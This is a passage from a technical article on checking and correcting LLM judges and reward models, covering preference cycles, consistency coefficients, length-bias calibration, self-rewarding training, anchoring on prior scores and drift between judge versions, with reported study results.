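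A rewording check changes how a prompt or response is phrased but not what it means, and counts how often the evaluator's preference reverses. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models with rewordings of this kind. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes its 28 transformations, which include paraphrasing, converting text to speech and back, and changes specific to code, mathematics and safety prompts. The benchmark reports the loss of accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers, but counting reversals needs no labels. Some transformations alter the meaning slightly, so not every reversal is a mistake.

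### Counting cycles

Suppose a judge compares five responses, A to E, in all ten pairs. The results match the ranking A, B, C, D, E, except that E beats B. This exception makes two triples circular. B beats C, C beats E, and E beats B; likewise, B beats D, D beats E, and E beats B.

Kendall and Smith proposed a coefficient of consistency for such cases in 1940, and Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply it to LLM judges:

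ζ = 1 − T / T_max,

where T is the number of circular triples and T_max the largest number possible. For n responses, T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. There is no need to search for the circles, because T equals the number of all triples minus the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over the responses, where w is a response's number of wins. Here the wins are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so T = 10 − (6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2. With five responses T_max is 120/24 = 5, which gives ζ = 1 − 24 · 2/120 = 0.6.

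A value of 0.6 is weak evidence of consistency, because a judge that flips a coin for each of the ten pairs averages 0.5 and reaches 0.6 or more 47% of the time. The coefficient also depends on the number of responses. If 20% of triples are circular, as here, ζ is 0.6 with five responses but only about 0.2 with hundreds.

Other papers measure cycles differently, and the same ten choices can look almost perfect or very poor:

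| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Choices to reverse for a consistent ranking | 1 of 10 |
| Triples that are circular | 20% |
| Sets of four responses that contain a cycle | 60% |
| Responses that belong to a cycle | 80% |

Much of the spread in published figures comes from differences in what is counted. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) counted triples. Four LLM judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles, and only 0.8% to 4.1% of the triples were circular when they judged coherence. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted responses and found that 68% of those compared by Qwen2.5-Max belonged to a cycle.

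An average can also hide a few very bad cases. Gupta and Kumar found at least one cycle in 33% to 67% of articles, depending on the judge and the criterion. For one article, 17 of Mistral-Small's 56 triples were circular, more than the 14 that coin flips would produce on average.

A judge without cycles may still produce a different ranking each time. A program that shuffles the responses and answers every comparison according to that order has a ζ of 1, but its next shuffle will produce an unrelated ranking. Pokharel and colleagues therefore measured both ζ and the stability of rankings, using three small LLMs to rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama had the highest ζ on all four datasets, while Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four and the lowest ζ on three. The researchers suggest first measuring ζ on all pairs of about 30 items. More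 comparisons won't make a judge with a low ζ more consistent, but they should help if ζ is high and the rankings are unstable.

### What a reward model passes automatically

As the earlier example of circular majorities showed, a reward model that scores each response separately can never produce a cycle. It also can't fail the order check, because it never processes the two responses together, and its choices can't conflict with its scores, because the scores determine the choices. A network with random weights would pass all three checks, so passing them isn't evidence of a reward model's quality. Pairwise preference models, which process both responses together, can fail the order and cycle checks, as an LLM judge can.

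The rewording check does apply to a reward model that scores responses separately. *reWordBench* found that minor changes in wording greatly reduced the accuracy of leading reward models, sometimes to far below chance. Random errors alone would lower accuracy only to about 50%, so a lower figure means that the new wording made the models favour the worse response. If the rewording affects the prompt, developers should compare the margins between responses' scores instead of the scores themselves, since each prompt may add its own constant to the scores. They can also compare a reward model with its earlier versions, or train it to give paraphrases similar scores. In *reWordBench*, this training roughly halved the drop in accuracy on hard chat questions.

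### Using the judge's full distribution

An LLM judge computes a probability for every possible score, but developers usually keep only the most likely score. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both receive a 4, although their average scores are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* uses the averages. It also has the judge score responses on a 100-point scale, then converts those scores to the original scale.

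When a judge compares two responses directly, *TrustJudge* adds up the probabilities of each outcome from both orders. Suppose that with A first, the judge gives A a 70% chance of winning, B 20% and a tie 10%, and that with B first, it gives A 40%, B 45% and a tie 15%. The usual procedure records a tie because the most likely winner changes with the order. The totals are 1.10 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.25 for a tie, so *TrustJudge* chooses A.

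Wang and colleagues tested this on responses to 580 questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, with reference verdicts that people had checked. In the table, a violation is a set of four responses with inconsistent choices, and accuracy is the share of choices that match the reference exactly.

| Judge | Conflict ratio: usual | TrustJudge | Violations: usual | TrustJudge | Accuracy: usual | TrustJudge |
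|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 32.4% | 8.1% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 3.8% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 1.9% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 11.7% | 2.8% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

G-Eval, an earlier method that also weights scores by their probabilities, achieved most of the reduction in the conflict ratio. The larger fall in violations is partly due to how violations are defined. Most of the original ones involved ties, for example when the judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. A method that produces fewer ties will have fewer of these violations, however accurate it is. The accuracy figures have a similar weakness, because a tie counts as wrong whenever the reference has a winner, so even replacing ties with guesses would raise measured accuracy.

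Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, avoided this problem by giving half a point for a tie, so guessing gains nothing on average. They used Llama-3.1-8B as the judge on RewardBench, with a tie as one of three possible verdicts. Accuracy was 56.7% when they took the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two verdicts, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities first. Contradictory verdicts therefore contain information about which response is better.

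Naming a winner in doubtful cases raised the mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the average as a graded preference gave the same accuracy with an error of 0.207. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that asking a judge to explain its reasoning before scoring concentrates its probabilities on fewer scores. With average scores, judges did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

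More consistent scores may also improve training slightly. Wang and colleagues used such scores to choose the preferences for training two language models. With GPT-4o judging instead of people, the models' length-adjusted win rates were 20.5% and 18.5%, compared with 19.1% and 16.8% after training on ordinary five-point scores.

Changing the judge's instructions can also help. Feng and colleagues had judges write one grading rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, which reduced order contradictions by 16%. Panels of different LLMs were usually a little more consistent than their best member, but debates between copies of one LLM mostly made judgments less consistent.

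### Removing cycles from training data and rankings

If a smaller judge trains on a strong LLM's verdicts, it may learn their contradictions too. *ELSPR* removes them before training. It finds each group of responses linked by cycles, ranks the group's members by their number of wins, and keeps only the verdicts that agree with this ranking. In the five-response example, B and C have two wins each and D and E have one each, so B ties with C and D with E. The method drops the verdict for E over B, which caused the cycles. It also drops those for B over C and D over E because they rank tied responses, which leaves seven of the ten verdicts.

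Yu and colleagues collected Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts on the responses of 14 language models and trained Qwen2.5-7B on either all of them or the roughly 80% that passed the filter. They tested both versions on responses from seven other models. The share of responses in cycles averaged 64.3% after training on all the verdicts and 50.5% after training on the filtered ones. Removing a random 20% had little effect, so the improvement came from which verdicts were removed, not from having fewer of them. But agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, which could be due to chance with about 650 test questions.

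Repairing a finished ranking achieved even less. Gupta and Kumar looked for the ranking that reverses the fewest of the judge's choices and compared it with a ranking by number of wins. They measured how well each agreed with the human ranking of eight summarization systems using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The repair raised τ from 0.571 to 0.643 for Llama, lowered it from 0.714 to 0.643 for GPT-4o-mini, and left it unchanged for the other two judges. With eight systems, each of these changes is equivalent to one pair switching order. Gupta and Kumar conclude that cycles are more useful for finding articles that people should check than for repairing rankings.

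### Prediction sets for individual scores

Gupta and Kumar also tried to flag unreliable scores with conformal prediction, which replaces a score with a set of plausible human scores. Unlike the consistency checks, this requires human labels. Suppose people have rated 99 responses on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers sort the absolute differences between the judge's scores and the human ones and take the 90th smallest. If that difference is 1, a judge's score of 3 becomes the set {2, 3, 4}. On average, at least 90% of such sets will contain the human score if new responses come from the same source as the labelled ones, but this condition fails when the responses come from a policy that is still being trained.

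The guarantee held in all 16 combinations of judge and criterion, but many of the sets were too wide to be useful. They contained about three of the five possible scores for relevance and almost all five for fluency and factual consistency.

Wider sets tended to go with larger errors, with a correlation of 0.58 over all 1,918 scores, but much of this came from differences between criteria. Within single criteria, the correlation ranged from −0.01 for relevance to 0.34 for factual consistency. This is expected because, once the cutoff is fixed, the width depends only on the judge's score. With a cutoff of 1, every 3 gets a set of three scores, {2, 3, 4}, and every 5 gets a set of two, {4, 5}, however difficult the response was to judge.

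### Whether consistent judges are accurate

Feng and colleagues argue that a judge's consistency closely tracks its accuracy, which would let developers choose judges without collecting labels. Their test has 650 questions with six answers each, requires 19,500 verdicts, and costs less than $7 to run. Across thirteen LLMs, the rank correlation between order contradictions and error rates was 0.80 on LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers, and 0.89 on questions from RewardBench 2.

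They also counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, which correlated with errors about as strongly. If a correct ranking exists, the judge must have made at least that many errors. This count adds little new evidence, though. Each pair with an order contradiction requires at least one change, and on similar answers such pairs account for at least 3.75 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 4.08 changes per question and 6.54 of GPT-5-Chat's 6.70. A low count also doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that ranks all six answers in exactly the wrong order needs no changes.

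The thirteen LLMs ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini-2.5-Pro, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that the more consistent of two similar judges is the better one. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small models that scored each response three times. Llama-3-8B repeated its scores exactly for 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but Qwen's scores were closer to the human ratings. In mathematics, Llama's scores had a correlation of 0.03 with the human ratings, compared with 0.51 for Qwen's.

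A low rate of cycles is no safer as a guide to whether a judge agrees with humans. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimated LLM judges' reliability from their comparisons alone. Judges with fewer cycles tended to get higher estimates, and the estimates correlated at 0.72 with the judges' performance against human rankings of summaries. But in Gupta and Kumar's test, Mistral-Small's ranking of the eight systems was almost unrelated to the human one (τ = 0.07), even though only 4.1% of its triples were circular (an average ζ of about 0.89).

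A judge can also be consistent because it overlooks differences that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the stability of verdicts when only surface features changed, and their responsiveness when the quality being judged changed. Judges that scored at least 0.90 on stability averaged 0.945 on that measure but only 0.319 on responsiveness. Developers can test responsiveness without collecting human votes, for instance by inserting a known error into a good answer and checking whether the verdict changes.

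### A judge that always prefers the longer answer

Suppose a judge scores responses by word count and compares three answers of 300, 200 and 100 words, of which only the shortest is correct. The longer answer wins in either order and on every repeat. There are no cycles, so ζ is 1, and the scores always match the choices. But the judge is wrong in both comparisons that involve the correct answer. Adding up its probabilities from both orders wouldn't help, because they are the same in each. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias.

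Of the checks above, only rewording could expose this bias, and only if it changed which answer was longer. Cutting the 300-word answer to 90 words without removing any claims would reverse the verdict, but an ordinary paraphrase probably wouldn't. Developers therefore have to suspect the bias before they can design a test for it.

Removing contradictions can even strengthen such a bias. Suppose that B, C, D and E in the earlier example run from longest to shortest, and that the judge usually favors longer responses but chose E over B only because B contained an obvious error. That choice creates both cycles, so the filter in *ELSPR* would delete the one verdict that was not based on length.

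Agreement with human votes may not reveal the problem either. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, simple models that used only the surface form of two responses reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

### When people's preferences run in circles

Cycle checks assume that the right preferences form a ranking. Majority preferences can fail to form one, and so can the preferences of one person who weighs several criteria. Suppose someone chooses whichever answer is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity. If three answers rank, from best to worst, XYZ on accuracy, YZX on clarity and ZXY on brevity, this person prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Ties can be inconsistent too, since a reader may notice no difference between A and B or between B and C but still prefer A to C.

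It is hard to say how often human raters contradict themselves. Feng and colleagues gave 20 graduate students part of their test, deliberately showing the two orders of each pair to different people. The verdicts were contradictory on 33% of pairs of similar answers, compared with 25% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation is an unreliable standard, but the 33% measures disagreement between people, not how often one person contradicts themselves.

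An evaluator that exactly reproduced the preferences of the person with three criteria would have a ζ of 0 on those three answers. One that ranked the answers strictly would have a ζ of 1 but get at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

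## Past scores, earlier versions and stored verdicts as references

Consistency checks compare judgments that an evaluator makes at about the same time. Developers usually also have a reward model's past scores, the weights of earlier versions, and records of past verdicts. They can use this history to correct an evaluator without collecting new labels. But this history shows what the evaluator did, which may differ from what people prefer, so each method needs an assumption in place of human judgments.

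### Subtracting a length trend from past scores

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a reward model's preference for long answers using only its recorded scores. They treat each score as a sum,

score = true quality + bias(length),

where the bias depends only on length and changes gradually with it. They also assume that true quality doesn't vary with length on average. Any trend of the recorded scores with length must then be bias, and subtracting it leaves the true quality plus a constant, which cancels in every margin.

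To estimate the trend, they use LOWESS, a standard method for drawing a smooth curve through scattered points. It finds the height of the curve for each response in four steps:

1. Take the recorded responses closest to it in length, for example the nearest third.
2. Give each of them the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its difference in length and D is the largest such difference in the group, so that the closest responses count most.
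3. Fit a weighted straight line of score against length, and read off its value at the response's own length.
4. Repeat the fit with less weight on responses far from the curve, so that a few unusual scores don't bend it.

The corrected score is the recorded score minus the height of the curve at that answer's length. Suppose the curve is at 1.0 for answers of 500 characters and at 1.8 for answers of 1,500. If the long answer has a recorded score of 2.0 and the short one has 1.5, the long answer leads by 0.5 points. The curve attributes 0.8 points to length, so after correction the short answer leads by 0.3.

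Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. On RewardBench, the method raised the average accuracy of 33 reward models by 2.93 points, or by 3.11 when Huang and colleagues first applied a fixed penalty per character. The worst-affected model lost about one point. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, and models with a strong length bias tended to gain the most. The same method gained 1.86 points when applied to headings, lists and bold text instead of length.

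RewardBench is a favourable test for such a correction, though, because the shorter response is the correct choice in 60% of its pairs and 90% of its hard chat questions. When Huang and colleagues multiplied the trend by a constant γ before subtracting it, the average gain was largest at γ = 1.4, which makes a reward model favour shorter answers. Part of the gain therefore arises because true quality varies with length on this benchmark, contrary to the method's assumption.

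A second test used the corrected scores for training. Two language models had each written five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and Huang and colleagues trained each model to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by a GPT-4 model and statistically adjusted for length.

| Language model and reward model | Win rate: original scores | Corrected scores | Characters per answer: original | Corrected |
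|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character achieved most of this gain, with 48.4% in the second row and 67.5% in the third. But the right penalty depends on the scale of a reward model's scores. When eight reward models ranked language models by win rate, the same penalty had no useful effect on one of them and worsened another's rankings. The regression adapts to each model's scale.

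### When quality does vary with length

We can't tell from the recorded scores whether the assumption holds, because they contain only the sum of quality and bias. In the example above, suppose 1,500-character answers really are better than 500-character ones by 0.6 points on average. Bias then accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.8 points. Subtracting 0.2 would leave the long answer ahead by 0.3, so the method has reversed a correct ranking.

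The opposite error can also occur. If users ask for brief answers, true quality might fall by 0.8 points over the same range while the bias adds 0.8. The curve is then flat, so the method corrects nothing even though the bias is large.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts asking for concise answers violate the assumption, and they suggest adjusting γ. In the first case, γ = 0.25 would give the right correction, but developers would need to know how much people value length, which usually requires human labels. In the second case, no γ works, since any multiple of a flat trend is flat. The direction of the error is also hard to guess. The six LLM judges in the Bridge study, for example, undervalued long answers. If such a judge's scores still rose somewhat with length, subtracting the trend would move its scores further from people's.

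A reward model can add a constant to all scores for a prompt, which causes a separate problem because the regression pools responses to many prompts. Suppose a reward model scores essays 2 points higher than answers to quick questions. Essays are longer, so the curve rises with length even if length makes no difference between two answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the curve would then penalize the longer of two essays for no reason. Regressing margins on differences in length avoids this, because the constant cancels within each pair. Huang and colleagues did this for GPT-4, which had compared responses in pairs, but they used individual scores for reward models.

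### Self-rewarding training

Earlier versions of an evaluator are easiest to obtain in self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024. A single language model is both policy and evaluator. In each round, it writes several responses to each prompt, scores them, and trains on preference pairs built from those scores, often with the highest-scoring response preferred to the lowest-scoring one. The updated model then starts the next round. People supply examples for initial fine-tuning but no preference labels after that.

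Yuan and colleagues had the model score its own responses as an LLM judge. They hoped each round would improve the model's judgment as well as its writing, and so produce better labels for the next round. But nothing in the loop checks the rankings, so a mistake in one round becomes a training label for the next, which can eventually make the model worse.

### Softening labels when two versions disagree

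Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, use the previous round's model as a check. Their models had about 7 or 8 billion parameters and did poorly as prompted judges, so they took the scores from the model's own probabilities instead:

score(y) = log π_t(y | x) − log π₀(y | x),

where π_t is the current model's probability of writing response y to prompt x, and π₀ is the original model's. A response scores highly if training has made the model more likely to write it. This score follows from the mathematics of direct preference optimization (DPO), which is also the training method, so the policy doubles as a reward model.

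The current and previous models each rank the same five responses. Their agreement rate is C = (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's τ, the measure used earlier to compare rankings of summarization systems. Without ties, C is the share of response pairs that both models put in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for opposite ones, and about 0.5 for unrelated ones.

Suppose the current model ranks the responses A, B, C, D, E, and the previous one ranks them A, C, B, D, E. They agree on nine of the ten pairs, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 and the agreement rate is 0.9. The training pair consists of the current model's best and worst responses, A and E. If z is the label that A is better, the loss is

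C · loss(z) + (1 − C) · loss(1 − z) = −0.9 · log σ(m) − 0.1 · log σ(−m),

where m is the margin of A over E according to the model in training. This loss is lowest when σ(m) is 0.9, which means a margin of 2.20. The agreement rate therefore works like the vote share in a soft label, with pairs of responses in place of voters.

In this example the models disagreed about B and C, but the method softened the label for A and E, which both models ranked the same way. The full algorithm is even less selective, because it averages the agreement rate over all prompts before training. If the two models agree completely on half of the prompts and on 60% of pairs in the other half, every training pair gets a label of 0.8. The method therefore reduces confidence equally for all pairs in a round, although Wang and colleagues motivate it by the need to learn less from unreliable pairs.

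### CREAM's results by round

The table shows average accuracy on five tests covering science, social reasoning and school mathematics. In the comparison with an outside reward model, InternLM2 scored the responses using the correct answers to the training questions.

| Stage | Llama-3: self-rewarding | CREAM | Outside reward model | Llama-2: self-rewarding | CREAM | Outside reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
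| After fine-tuning | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 49.4% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| Round 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% | 83.1% | 48.0% | 48.8% | 58.9% |
| Round 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 40.1% | 50.5% | 59.4% |
| Round 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% | – | – | – | – |
| Round 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% | – | – | – | – |
| Round 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% | – | – | – | – |

With Llama-3, CREAM prevented the decline seen in ordinary self-rewarding training and finished the second round ahead of the outside reward model. With Llama-2, it gained about one point over two rounds, while the outside reward model gained ten. Comparing a model with its earlier version helps only if the model's rankings are already fairly good, and even with CREAM they were right on no more than 70% of test pairs.

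Wang and colleagues also tried measuring agreement with the outside reward model instead of the previous version. After one round, this raised Llama-2's average from 48.8% to 50.2% but made almost no difference for Llama-3. Most of the outside model's advantage for Llama-2 therefore came from ranking the responses, which a softer label can't replace.

It is less clear why CREAM works. A fixed agreement rate, chosen from five values, gave Llama-3 only 81.3% after two rounds, so adjusting the rate between rounds seems to matter. But the paper reports the first round's average agreement as 0.39 in its breakdown of the training data and as 0.73 in a comparison of methods. At 0.39, the loss gives more weight to the reversed label than to the original, and its minimum is at a margin of −0.45. Wang and colleagues consider 0.39 acceptable because it is far from a complete reversal. If 0.39 is right,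 though, the first round's improvement can't have come from following the model's rankings more cautiously, because training pushed slightly against them.

The figure may be low because CREAM compares two different kinds of score in the first round. The previous model in that round is the original model, so its score would be zero for every response. CREAM uses that model's plain log probability instead.

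In later rounds the average agreement was between 0.81 and 0.92, so the labels were nearly as confident as ordinary ones. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because each model has just trained on the previous one's rankings. Any bias both versions share stays in the labels.

### Two evaluators inside one model

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compare a model's judgments when prompted as an LLM judge with the scores from the same version's own probabilities, as in CREAM. When they trained Mistral-7B by ordinary self-rewarding, the two disagreed on about 50% of new pairs in every round, the rate expected by chance.

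Their method uses a pair for preference training only if both evaluators choose the same winner, so unlike CREAM it treats each pair separately. It also adds a loss that pulls the two evaluators' probabilities together and moves them closer to 0 or 1. An evaluator's probability serves as a target only if it is above 70% for one of the responses. Suppose the probability-based score gives the first response an 80% chance of being better, and the judge gives it 40%. The first evaluator's probability qualifies as a target, but the judge's does not, because it gives the second response only 60%. Training therefore moves the judge's probability for the first response towards 80%, even if the second response is better.

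The table shows length-adjusted win rates for Mistral-7B against GPT-4 Turbo, again with a GPT-4 model as the judge. The outside reward model was Skywork.

| Stage | Self-rewarding | Outside reward model | Self-consistent rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 10.7% | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| Round 1 | 12.6% | 12.1% | 14.5% |
| Round 2 | 11.4% | 14.1% | 18.5% |
| Round 3 | 10.7% | 15.9% | 24.9% |

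Zhou and colleagues suggest that the outside reward model did worse because it was trained on other models' outputs. Some of the difference may also come from two additions that target known biases. Their judge averages its verdicts over two prompts and both orders of the responses, and later rounds penalize length. Removing either addition from the last round lowered the win rate by 1.1 to 1.5 points, while removing the filter or the consistency loss lowered it by 2.2 to 2.5.

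On RewardBench, the two evaluators were more accurate on pairs where they agreed than either was alone, so their agreement is some evidence that a judgment is correct. In this experiment, accuracy on those pairs was higher with the consistency loss than under ordinary self-rewarding, even though the loss could weaken this signal by making the evaluators agree on a wrong answer. But the loss doesn't use people's preferences, so this result may not hold for a model whose more confident evaluator is the less accurate one.

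### Showing a judge its earlier scores

An LLM judge can also use its history directly if developers put past verdicts into its prompt, whereas a typical reward model scores a prompt and a response without seeing any earlier scores. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews evaluators that gather evidence over several steps, some of which store findings, material from earlier cases and lessons from past evaluations. An earlier survey, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), describes systems that store a user's preference labels and reuse them when judging for the same person. This is meant to keep judgments consistent, although old labels may need less weight as preferences change.

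Consistency with a past verdict is useful only if the verdict was right. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what happens when the past score is meaningless. Eight LLM judges rated 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, but the prompt did not disclose this.

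Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings than they did without the added information, by an average of 0.71 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and between 0.02 and 0.27 for the other five. Even a modest shift can change many decisions near a pass mark. The share of accepted texts fell by 22 percentage points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and by 14 for GPT-4.1. Some of this effect may come from the attempt number or from calling the text a revision. On a piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average rating fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt only called it a revision, and to 4.36 when the prompt also included the other details.

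The judges didn't simply average the old score with their own. In the creative-writing example, GPT-4.1's preferred rating was the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, but on a summary its rating rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point of prior score. All the prior scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high one would raise ratings.

An earlier verdict can also sway categorical judgments. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 re-examine 441 decisions by an older classifier that checked marketing messages for prohibited content, and they used human labels to determine which answers were correct. When the classifier had been wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the right label in 21.6% of cases without seeing the old label, but in only 11.3% when shown it. The researchers also showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for messages that the classifier had labelled correctly.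 GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly on its own, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10%).

Telling the judge to ignore the earlier information had mixed results. With this warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the second group of messages was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label. But the warning barely changed the downward shift in ratings of the summary (−0.46 points, compared with −0.43 before), and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the shift to −0.63. Leaving old scores out of the prompt is more reliable. This is particularly important when a judge re-scores an anchor set, since seeing the old scores could make the judge look more stable than it is.

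Earlier verdicts on other items can also affect a model's judgments. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models yes-or-no questions about code, user posts and nutrition, either in a new conversation or after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history changed the probability of a "no" by about 5 percentage points on average, and negative histories had about one and a half times the effect of positive ones.

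### What retrieved precedents do

Past verdicts on similar cases seem more useful than a random score, since they show how a general rule applies. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a past case's facts from that of its recorded decision. The prompted language models in the study decided refund and insurance claims under written policies. An LLM judge that retrieves old verdicts works in a similar way, although the models in the study were not reward models and did not score another model's outputs.

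Each model read a policy, a new request and three past cases. The requests were close calls. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved each one in some of four attempts and denied it in others. Each past case was a near-copy of the request, with a few details changed so that it clearly called for approval or denial. The researchers could then change the recorded decisions while keeping the facts the same.

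One customer requested a refund for a game bought 9 days earlier and played for 3 hours, because an update had removed an advertised feature. The policy guaranteed refunds only for games played for less than 2 hours and left other requests to the reviewer's discretion. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six attempts when the three past cases were marked as denied, and in all six when they were marked as approved.

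Changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised the approval rate on six fictional organizations' policies by 54 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 31 for both GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. On nine paraphrased real policies, the increase was 42 points for DeepSeek and 33 for Luna. The table shows DeepSeek's approval rates on the real policies. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of requests.

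| Recorded decisions | Facts of the past cases support approval | Facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| Not shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect to their recorded decisions. When the cases were shown without decisions, DeepSeek approved the new request 26 percentage points less often if they deserved approval than if they deserved denial. A customer who has played for 3 hours may look less deserving next to three who played for less than 2. Even correctly decided past cases therefore lowered the approval rate, whether they were approvals or denials, to 44.1% and 28.7%.

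This effect might have been a useful correction if the comparison revealed real weaknesses in the requests. To test this, three people judged 40 of the requests without seeing past cases and reached a verdict on 39. The facts lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 25 points on requests the people approved and by 23 points on those they denied. The comparison therefore made DeepSeek stricter on good requests as well as bad ones. With so few requests, however, the true effects in the two groups could differ by more than 20 points in either direction.

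The effect of recorded decisions depends on how the system chooses past cases. When Yao and colleagues used near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the recorded decisions moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 9 points instead of 43, while the facts still moved it by 22. With such past cases, the recorded decisions moved approval by only 4 points on a set of mostly requests that DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. Retrieving the most similar cases therefore gives wrong verdicts the most influence, especially on borderline decisions.

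### Re-deciding stored verdicts

One safeguard is to have a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts and show the new decision instead of the stored one. Yao and colleagues tested this on 468 past cases under the fictional policies, after reversing a quarter of the stored decisions. They aimed in advance to reduce the effect of wrong decisions by at least 70%. The four versions they tested reduced it by only 31% to 50%, and the results were too uncertain to rule out no reduction.

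That measure also counted wrong decisions that the checking model introduced. A later analysis measured only how far the new decisions moved towards the reversed ones, compared with decisions made from the correct store. The table gives this movement in percentage points, first for random reversals and then for reversals of the cases the system was most likely to retrieve.

| Information shown with the new request | Random reversals | Reversals of likely cases |
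|---|---|---|
| Past cases with stored decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Past cases with no decisions | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Past cases that DeepSeek decided again | −2.0 | 4.9 |
| Past cases that Haiku decided again | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

Re-deciding removed most of the influence of the reversed decisions. Leaving the decisions out worked about as well for random reversals and requires no extra model calls. However, removing all past cases lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on 44 test cases with a definite answer from 94.7% to 89.4%, even though a quarter of the stored decisions were wrong.

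The test was also easier than correcting a real store of verdicts would be. DeepSeek had already decided most of the stored cases correctly twice, so it could usually restore a decision that the researchers had reversed. In practice, many wrong verdicts would come from the evaluator's own biases, and the same model would tend to repeat the mistake when it decided the case again.

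## Detecting when the evaluator has changed

Suppose an LLM judge scores a chatbot's answers every day, and the average falls from 0.80 to 0.74. Either the answers have become worse or the judge has become harsher, and the chatbot's developers can't tell which from the scores alone. If they guess wrong, they may withdraw a good update or ignore a real decline. It is easier to miss a judge becoming more lenient, because the average can stay steady while the answers get worse.

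An LLM judge behind a commercial interface can change without notice, whereas developers know when they retrain or replace a reward model.

### How far a new version moves the scores

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve LLM judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The panel included five pairs of an older model and its successor, and the average score differed between the two models in every pair.

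| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

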